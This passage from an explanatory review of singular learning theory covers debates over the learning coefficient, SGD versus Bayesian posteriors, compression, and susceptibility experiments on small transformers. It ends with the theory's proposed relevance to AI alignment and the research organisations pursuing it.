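The error formula also qualifies Hoogland's claim that singular learners keep an optimal balance between memorizing and generalizing throughout learning. In the example above, the complex region's better fit lowers its error by 0.01, while its higher $\lambda$ raises it by $20/n$, so it predicts new examples better once $n$ passes 2,000. But the posterior stays concentrated in the simple region until $n$ is almost 20,000, because free energy adds up the errors on all the examples so far, and the complex region's later gains must first offset its larger early errors.

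### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepted Watanabe's theorems but denied that they explain why neural networks generalize. Skalse, who had worked on the question himself, gave the example of a model with 15 weights that computes

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

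Suppose the only data point is $x=1$, $y=1$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, and the constant is intuitively the best guess. A model can compute $x^4$ by fixing one weight at 1 and keeping the other four products at zero, which it can do in many ways, whereas computing the constant requires five weights whose product is exactly 1. Skalse concluded that $x^4$ has the lowest RLCT and that this learner is biased toward complicated functions.

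His ranking is right, but $\lambda$ does not produce it. A product of $k$ weights contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$ whether it must equal 0 or 1, but its multiplicity is $k$ in the first case, as with $a^2b^2$ for $k=2$, and 1 in the second. So $\lambda$ is 5/2 whichever of the five functions is the truth, while $m$ is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant. Only the small $\log\log n$ term favours $x^4$. The objection still holds, because it is easy to build a model in which $\lambda$ itself differs. For $f(x)=ax^4+b^3$, $\lambda$ is 2/3 when the truth is $x^4$ and 1 when the truth is the constant.

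Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has written several papers on SLT with Hoogland, agreed in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that such models exist. He said the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting *within a given model*, not how simple the function is in itself. Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how overparametrized models, which have more weights than the data seem to justify, can generalize at all, subject to doubts about infinite data, SGD and some technical conditions. He conceded that SLT was far from answering aS second question, why neural networks generalize on the data people use, since it did not explain what distinguishes networks from other singular models or what makes data "natural".

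Skalse said he could not have described his criticism better himself, but he and Murfet still differed over how much SLT contributes. Murfet thinks it reduces the second question to why networks trained on natural data have a low loss, a low $\lambda$ and a low $\nu$. Skalse accepted that this reduction was not trivial, but thought researchers would make more progress by studying which functions different settings of the weights produce. He believes simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's weight space than complicated ones.

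Hoogland makes nearly the same distinction in the essay. He says that internal model selection explains why networks are able to generalize, but not why any of their low-loss solutions should have a low RLCT. He also says that the automatic trade-off explains why networks generalize "in practice", which is more than Murfet was willing to defend.

One commenter gave a reason to expect low $\lambda$ and simplicity to go together in neural networks. In the commenter's example, a network with three hidden neurons generates the data, and the learner has four. The learner can switch off its spare neuron by setting that neuron's output weights to zero, which leaves its input weights free to take any value. If the data required all four neurons, this freedom would disappear and $\lambda$ would be higher. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. He thought the correlation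 almost certainly exists, but that the mathematics of SLT doesn't establish it.

His other objection was that SLT's theorems concern unlimited data, where classical theory already guarantees generalization. The theorems also require analytic losses, which networks with the common ReLU activation do not have (ReLU outputs zero for every negative input). In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* he gives the example of the loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$. Like $a^2b^2$, it is zero on a cross, but its crossing point does not come to dominate the posterior. Murfet answered that only experiments could show how far the asymptotic formulas apply, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well on fairly small samples in a toy model.

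### From Bayesian learning to SGD

All of this concerns a learner that samples from a posterior, not SGD. Skalse did not think this mattered much, because in experiments he had worked on, SGD found functions similar to those found by sampling weights that fit the data. Murfet thought the difference between SGD and sampling was probably bigger than Skalse did. Another commenter, who had studied networks that learn modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), called the distinction "much more important than many people realize". Such networks sometimes memorize the training examples even when a solution that generalizes is available. Skalse answered that a posterior also gives memorizing solutions some probability, so the test is whether SGD finds them more often than posterior sampling would.

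In September 2026, Levine still called this "a central open question". He proposes starting with deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together. Mathematicians can solve the training of these networks exactly from suitable starting weights. The loss falls in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and Levine asks whether a measure like $\lambda$ rises with each drop. This question is hard to state precisely because the plateaus are at saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some directions, and the local learning coefficient is defined only at minima.

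Gradient descent with a fixed level of random noise samples from a Bayesian posterior if it runs for long enough, because the noise eventually carries it over any barrier. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that it matters whether one takes the limit of zero noise or infinite time first. Without noise, gradient descent can stay in a poor local minimum forever, whereas a posterior corresponding to extremely small noise doesn't get stuck, because it describes where the process would be after unlimited time.

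Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers a mechanism by which noisy training could favour singular solutions. He studies a continuous-time version of gradient descent with equally strong noise in all directions, starting at zero loss, in the limit of a small learning rate. With the loss $a^4b^2$, for example, points on the line $b=0$ have $\lambda=1/2$, except where it crosses the line $a=0$, and points on $a=0$ have $\lambda=1/4$. A process that starts on the first line drifts towards the second, with a pull that grows without limit as it approaches, and never leaves the second line after reaching it. With $a^2b^2$, the process moves along one line to the crossing point and stops there.

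Larsson derives this behaviour for individual sets of solutions but does not prove that the full process converges to it. His method also does not yet cover noise that varies with direction and position, as it does in real SGD. His $\lambda$ is defined for the training loss on a fixed dataset, while Watanabe's theorems use the population loss. Larsson leaves open how the two are related.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but indirect. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to generalize. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points and estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone. Training accuracy soon neared its maximum. The estimate of $\lambda$ rose to a peak,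 then fell while accuracy on unseen examples rose sharply. A standard measure of curvature followed a similar course through the transition, but later increased again while the estimate of $\lambda$ kept falling.

One would expect this if SGD moved from a complex solution to a simpler one, but it does not show that a low $\lambda$ caused the move. The training also included weight decay, which favors simpler solutions by itself. The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive do not resolve this either. For their network of 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give a $\lambda$ of at most about 27,000 for memorization and about 81,000 for a typical solution that generalizes, the reverse of the expected order. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen, and the second would be lower if the network effectively used fewer neurons. Cullen and colleagues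 say that a complete theoretical connection between the posterior and SGD is still missing.

### Description length

When Hoogland wrote the essay, he called the exact link between $\lambda$ and description length an open question. He later helped to establish one. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, with Hoogland and Murfet among the co-authors, consider a sender who transmits a dataset in two parts: first a description of a model, then the data encoded with that model's help. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the length achievable with the true distribution by only

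$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

These are the same complexity terms as in the free energy.

The proof generalizes Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument that flat minima take fewer bits to describe. The sender describes a model by pointing to the set of weights that give nearly the same predictions. The length of this description is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume of weight space to the volume of that set. Greater precision makes this description longer but the encoded data shorter, and the best compromise is a tolerance of about $1/n$. At that tolerance, the volume formula gives the terms above, whatever the shape of the set. The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

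Urdshals and colleagues then tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training. They measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount, and compared this with its estimated $\lambda$. Models with a higher $\lambda$ were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Since nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large transformer, this agreement is also useful evidence that the estimates measure something real.

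This gives compression theory a less arbitrary measure of redundancy than the hand-picked families of compressed networks that Hoogland criticized. However, the code is short for distributions that are easy to specify in a particular architecture. In Skalse's polynomial model, with enough data, the code would be shorter for $x^4$ than for the constant.

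## From thermodynamics to statistical physics, and the case for alignment

The essay's title refers to the history of physics. Thermodynamics describes a gas by a few bulk quantities, such as its energy, temperature and entropy, without reference to molecules. Statistical physics derives those quantities from the motion of the molecules and also describes how the parts of a system vary together. Hoogland places SLT at the thermodynamics stage. A physical system held at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy) is lowest, and a Bayesian learner similarly trades loss against complexity. The learning coefficient λ is a bulk quantity because it gives one number for a whole region of weights.

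A number like λ leaves out a lot. Suppose two small models learn from the single example $x=1$, $y=1$. The first computes $uvx$ and has loss $(uv-1)^2$. The second computes $ux$, ignores $v$ and has loss $(u-1)^2$. Both have λ = 1/2, because in each only one direction in weight space affects the loss. But if we draw weights from the posterior near $u=v=1$, $u$ tends to be high when $v$ is low in the first model, because the posterior favors weights whose product is close to 1. In the second model, $u$ and $v$ vary independently. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ therefore distinguishes two models that have the same λ.

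Physicists call averages such as $\mathbb{E}[w_iw_j]$ and $\mathbb{E}[w_iw_jw_k]$ correlation functions. Hoogland hoped they would show *how* a network generalizes, meaning which solution it learns and how its parts implement it, whereas λ only helps explain why it can generalize at all. The essay presents this as a research plan and reports no results.

### Measuring how a network responds to its data

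The plan has since produced a family of measurements called susceptibilities. In physics, a magnetic susceptibility is the change in a material's magnetization when someone applies a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, with Hoogland and Murfet among the co-authors, replace the field with a small change in the training data. They mix a little of another distribution $q'$ into the original one,

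$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q',$$

and choose some quantity $\phi(w)$ that depends on the weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi$ changes as $h$ increases from zero:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\;R'-R\big].$$

Here $R$ and $R'$ are the population losses on $q$ and $q'$, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the posterior concentrates. The covariance uses only the posterior for the original data, so researchers can estimate the response without retraining the network. They sample weights as they do when estimating λ, and measure how the losses vary together. Hoogland wanted correlations of this general kind, although these are between losses rather than individual weights.

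Baker and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For each head, $\phi$ was the increase in loss when only that head's weights varied. The average of $\phi$ is closely related to a learning coefficient for the head alone, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the head's complexity changes with the data. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and measured every head's response to giving each token slightly more weight. They then analyzed the responses with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers.

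The first pattern was nearly the same for every head and reflected the division of text into words. The second separated the five heads of the *induction circuit* from the other eleven. This circuit continues repeated phrases. If "Prior Art" has appeared earlier in a document and "Prior" comes up again, the circuit predicts "Art". The same split appeared in all four copies of the model that Baker and colleagues trained from different random seeds.

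They already knew of this circuit from earlier work on the same model, so the experiment checks the method against a known answer. The pattern is also faint, accounting for 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, while the first pattern accounts for more than 95% in each. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their main limitation, because nobody yet understands well how the sampling settings affect the estimates.

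Later work extended the method. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that 780,000 such measurements on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, form clusters that people can interpret, including sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 16-by-16 grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. They predicted from the susceptibilities that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparsely filled grids. When they retrained it on data skewed towards sparse grids, it learned to produce connected paths faster, and when they skewed the data towards dense grids, it learned more slowly. Ege Erdil had asked for predictions of this sort in response to the preface. This one is modest, since a person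 might have guessed that a model would learn more about paths from sparse grids, which leave fewer alternative routes.

### Choosing data to shape a network

If susceptibilities give the effect of a change in the data, one can also work backwards from a desired effect to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect the susceptibilities into a matrix $\chi$, so that a small change $dh$ in the data changes the measured quantities by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. To get a desired change, they compute

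$$dh=\chi^{+}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, or comes closest to it.

Their first experiment used the induction circuit. They scored every training token on the second pattern that Baker and colleagues had found, then retrained the model with the tokens most typical of repeated phrases given a weight of zero, one, two or four. They trained four models for each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and worked more strongly. Models with the normal weight of one usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three.

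It is not very surprising that a model trained on data without repeated phrases doesn't learn to repeat phrases. The second experiment is more interesting because it tests behaviour on data the model never saw. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training set left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as ")(", so a model could fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Only the omitted strings can show which rule a model has learned, because it will accept them if it counts and reject them if it checks the nesting.

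Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that had learned each rule, and looked for training strings that would raise the λ of one solution more than that of the other. They found two types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" strings have nearly equal counts. Both rules reject both types, so adding them gives the model no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

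| Training data | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Falls for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. For the second, Wang and Murfet chose the "almost equal" strings to make counting more complex. The strings made nesting simpler instead, but models still moved towards nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny ones. In both cases, models shifted towards the rule whose relative complexity had fallen, as SLT predicts when two solutions have equal loss. This makes the results some of the better evidence that SGD, like the posterior, favours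 a low λ.

Wang and Murfet also had advantages that a safety researcher would probably lack. They knew both rules in advance, had trained examples of each, and could tell them apart by testing on the omitted strings. They acknowledge that their models were small, that the measurements took a lot of computation, and that the connection to safety properties needs further study.

### Vaintrob's objection

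Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, admires much of this research, including the "elegant result" of Baker and colleagues, but denies that it confirms SLT. By "thermodynamic" he means quantities such as free energy, heat capacity and susceptibility, which one can define for any Bayesian learner. The formula for $\chi$ supports this, since it holds whether or not the model is singular. SLT's further claim is that the singularities of the loss determine these quantities when there is enough data. Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that large networks are ever trained on enough data for it to apply.

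He gives two reasons. First, the theorem keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of examples grows without limit, and in the worst case the data needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. Second, the theorem's value of λ depends on the singularity being exact. The loss $a^2b^2$ has λ = 1/2, but adding $0.001(a^2+b^2)$ leaves a single bowl-shaped minimum at the origin, where λ = 1. The posterior does not settle into that bowl until there are well over a million examples. With fewer, the measured λ is below 1 because the loss still partly resembles $a^2b^2$. The measurement reflects a real property of the model at that amount of data, but it does not match the value in the theorem. Vaintrob thinks this is common, because small imperfections in the architecture or data destroy most singularities.

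For his first example, modular addition, he cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, which treats a wide network as a large population of neurons. It predicts that, to a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and that the outputs are roughly correct because the neurons' errors average out. Experiments that approximate Bayesian learning support this prediction. Every neuron then contributes to the free energy, which depends on the whole distribution of weights and not on any one singular point. SLT requires λ to be a rational number, but the corresponding quantity here comes from an integral whose value need not be rational. In an idealized version, this description holds until the number of examples is exponential in the number of neurons.

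The second example factorizes a large weight matrix into two smaller ones. SLT gives a useful answer if the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are either exactly zero or clearly above zero. Vaintrob says that in trained networks most of them fall off gradually, roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$ with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the hundredth value is still 16% of the first and the thousandth is 6%, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. He finds that SLT then gets even the free energy's growth rate wrong. He calls this example "particularly damning", though he leaves out much of the mathematics and grants that matrix factorization may be a poor model of learning in general.

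Murfet had told Skalse that only experiments could show how far the asymptotic formulas apply, and Vaintrob's examples are evidence that in some cases they don't. The examples do not undermine the susceptibility experiments, which use measurements at realistic amounts of data. But a researcher who finds that estimates of λ or $\chi$ track something useful would need a separate argument to show that the geometry of singularities explains why. Vaintrob still hopes that singularities in some smaller set of variables, other than the weights, will turn out to matter.

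### Why a theory of learning might help with alignment

The body of the essay does not argue that its ideas matter for alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems try to do what people want. The nearest thing to such an argument is in the comments, where a reader hoped that understanding generalization would one day let people ask for models that "generalise and be safe", and Hoogland replied, "This I can stand behind."

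Hoogland wrote in the preface that a mathematical theory of learning could help researchers develop and scale tools for interpreting networks, inspire better experiments, and give theorists and experimentalists a common language. He also listed three risks. A good theory could make AI more capable, as mechanics made it possible to reach the moon. A wrong one could direct attention away from important parts of the problem. And theory could absorb talented people who would be more useful elsewhere. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks, provided researchers became careful about what they published once the theory proved useful in practice. He considered it fortunate that it had not yet done so.

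*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) made the full argument two years later. It starts from the observation that most alignment methods work by shaping training data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or train it on people's preferences between answers. The data affect the structure that forms inside the model, and that structure determines how the model behaves in new situations. Two models can do equally well in training and on every test while computing their answers differently, and may then behave differently after deployment. The paper concludes that testing cannot provide enough assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, and that developers need to understand each step from data to behaviour.

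SLT gives a reason to worry about alignment. Suppose the training data specify aligned behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest loss, but a simpler solution follows the specification in nearly all cases. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution until it has enough data. Even the trillions of tokens used to train modern language models may not be enough. With a trillion tokens and an aligned solution whose λ is higher by a million, the learner still prefers the simpler solution if its loss is less than about 0.00003 nats per token higher. A model that did 1 nat worse on one token in 100,000 would be within that margin, and those tokens could be the ones that matter for safety.

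This shows only that such a failure is possible. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect aligned behaviour to be the more complex solution, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, but they do not measure its complexity. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers first approached a simpler solution to a family of regression problems and later moved to a more complex one, with a higher estimated λ. The simpler solution generalized and the more complex one relied on memorization, so a preference for simplicity can also help.

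They answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers came to need thermodynamics as they pushed pressures and temperatures higher. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand. They point to recent successes in finding interpretable structure in large language models, but accept that the degree of understanding safety requires may be out of reach. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, tells the steam-engine story in more detail, which partly supports the case for trial and error. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, all practical measures that came decades before the theory.

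In the same talk, Hoogland said that alignment techniques are ordinary deep learning techniques with different data. This makes the first risk in his preface harder to avoid, because developers who can use a theory to find data that produce good values should also be able to use it to find data that produce new capabilities.

### From familiar data to new situations

Alignment researchers worry most about behaviour in situations that training did not cover, but the essay's theory assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the old. In the talk, Hoogland said that SLT "solves" the same-distribution problem for Bayesian learners, using quotation marks because the result needs conditions about large amounts of data. For a small shift in the data, the susceptibility gives the first correction. For larger shifts, he hoped that a few more terms of the same expansion might be enough,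 as they often are in physics.

This approach has two difficulties. First, a susceptibility describes how the learner would change if its *training* data changed slightly, whereas a deployed model usually keeps its weights and receives new inputs. Calculating the susceptibility also requires the model's losses on examples from the new distribution, and anyone who has those examples can test the model on them directly. Second, SLT itself predicts that a posterior can switch abruptly from one region to another. An expansion around the present solution is a poor guide to what happens after such a switch, and the practical estimates sample only weights close to the trained network.

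A more promising answer is that structure measured on familiar data can be used to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar data. The parentheses experiment is a small example, since Wang and Murfet changed how models treated the omitted strings without training on them. They still had to test the models on those strings to tell which solution was which, because λ measures how complex a solution is, and a solution with a low λ can behave well or badly on unfamiliar data.

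Reinforcement learning also violates the assumption in Watanabe's standard theorems that examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The model learns from the results of its own actions, so its behaviour helps determine what data it sees next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say any adequate theory must deal with this, because developers increasingly train models this way.

Hoogland and his colleagues have pursued these questions through two organisations. Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and a budget of 145,000 dollars. By early 2025 it had applied its methods to models with billions of weights, but it said its scientific results did not yet establish that the work would make a difference to safety. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a larger nonprofit called Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in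 *Import AI 461*. It changed its name to Resolution two weeks later because a formal verification startup was already using the first name, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and the founders include Hoogland and Murfet. Resolution has since merged with Timaeus and is approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has committed 108 million dollars, with a further 52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

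Resolution wants principled reasons to believe that alignment observed in training and tests will carry over to situations nobody can easily control. It treats SLT as one of several bets, none of which it considers highly likely to succeed alone. Its founders write that SLT might show when and where to intervene in training (the "knobs"), but not how the model should behave (the settings). For that they look to other work, such as scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They also hope to prove that, under assumptions about the training process, some training methods become safe given enough data and training time. They do not aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks themselves.
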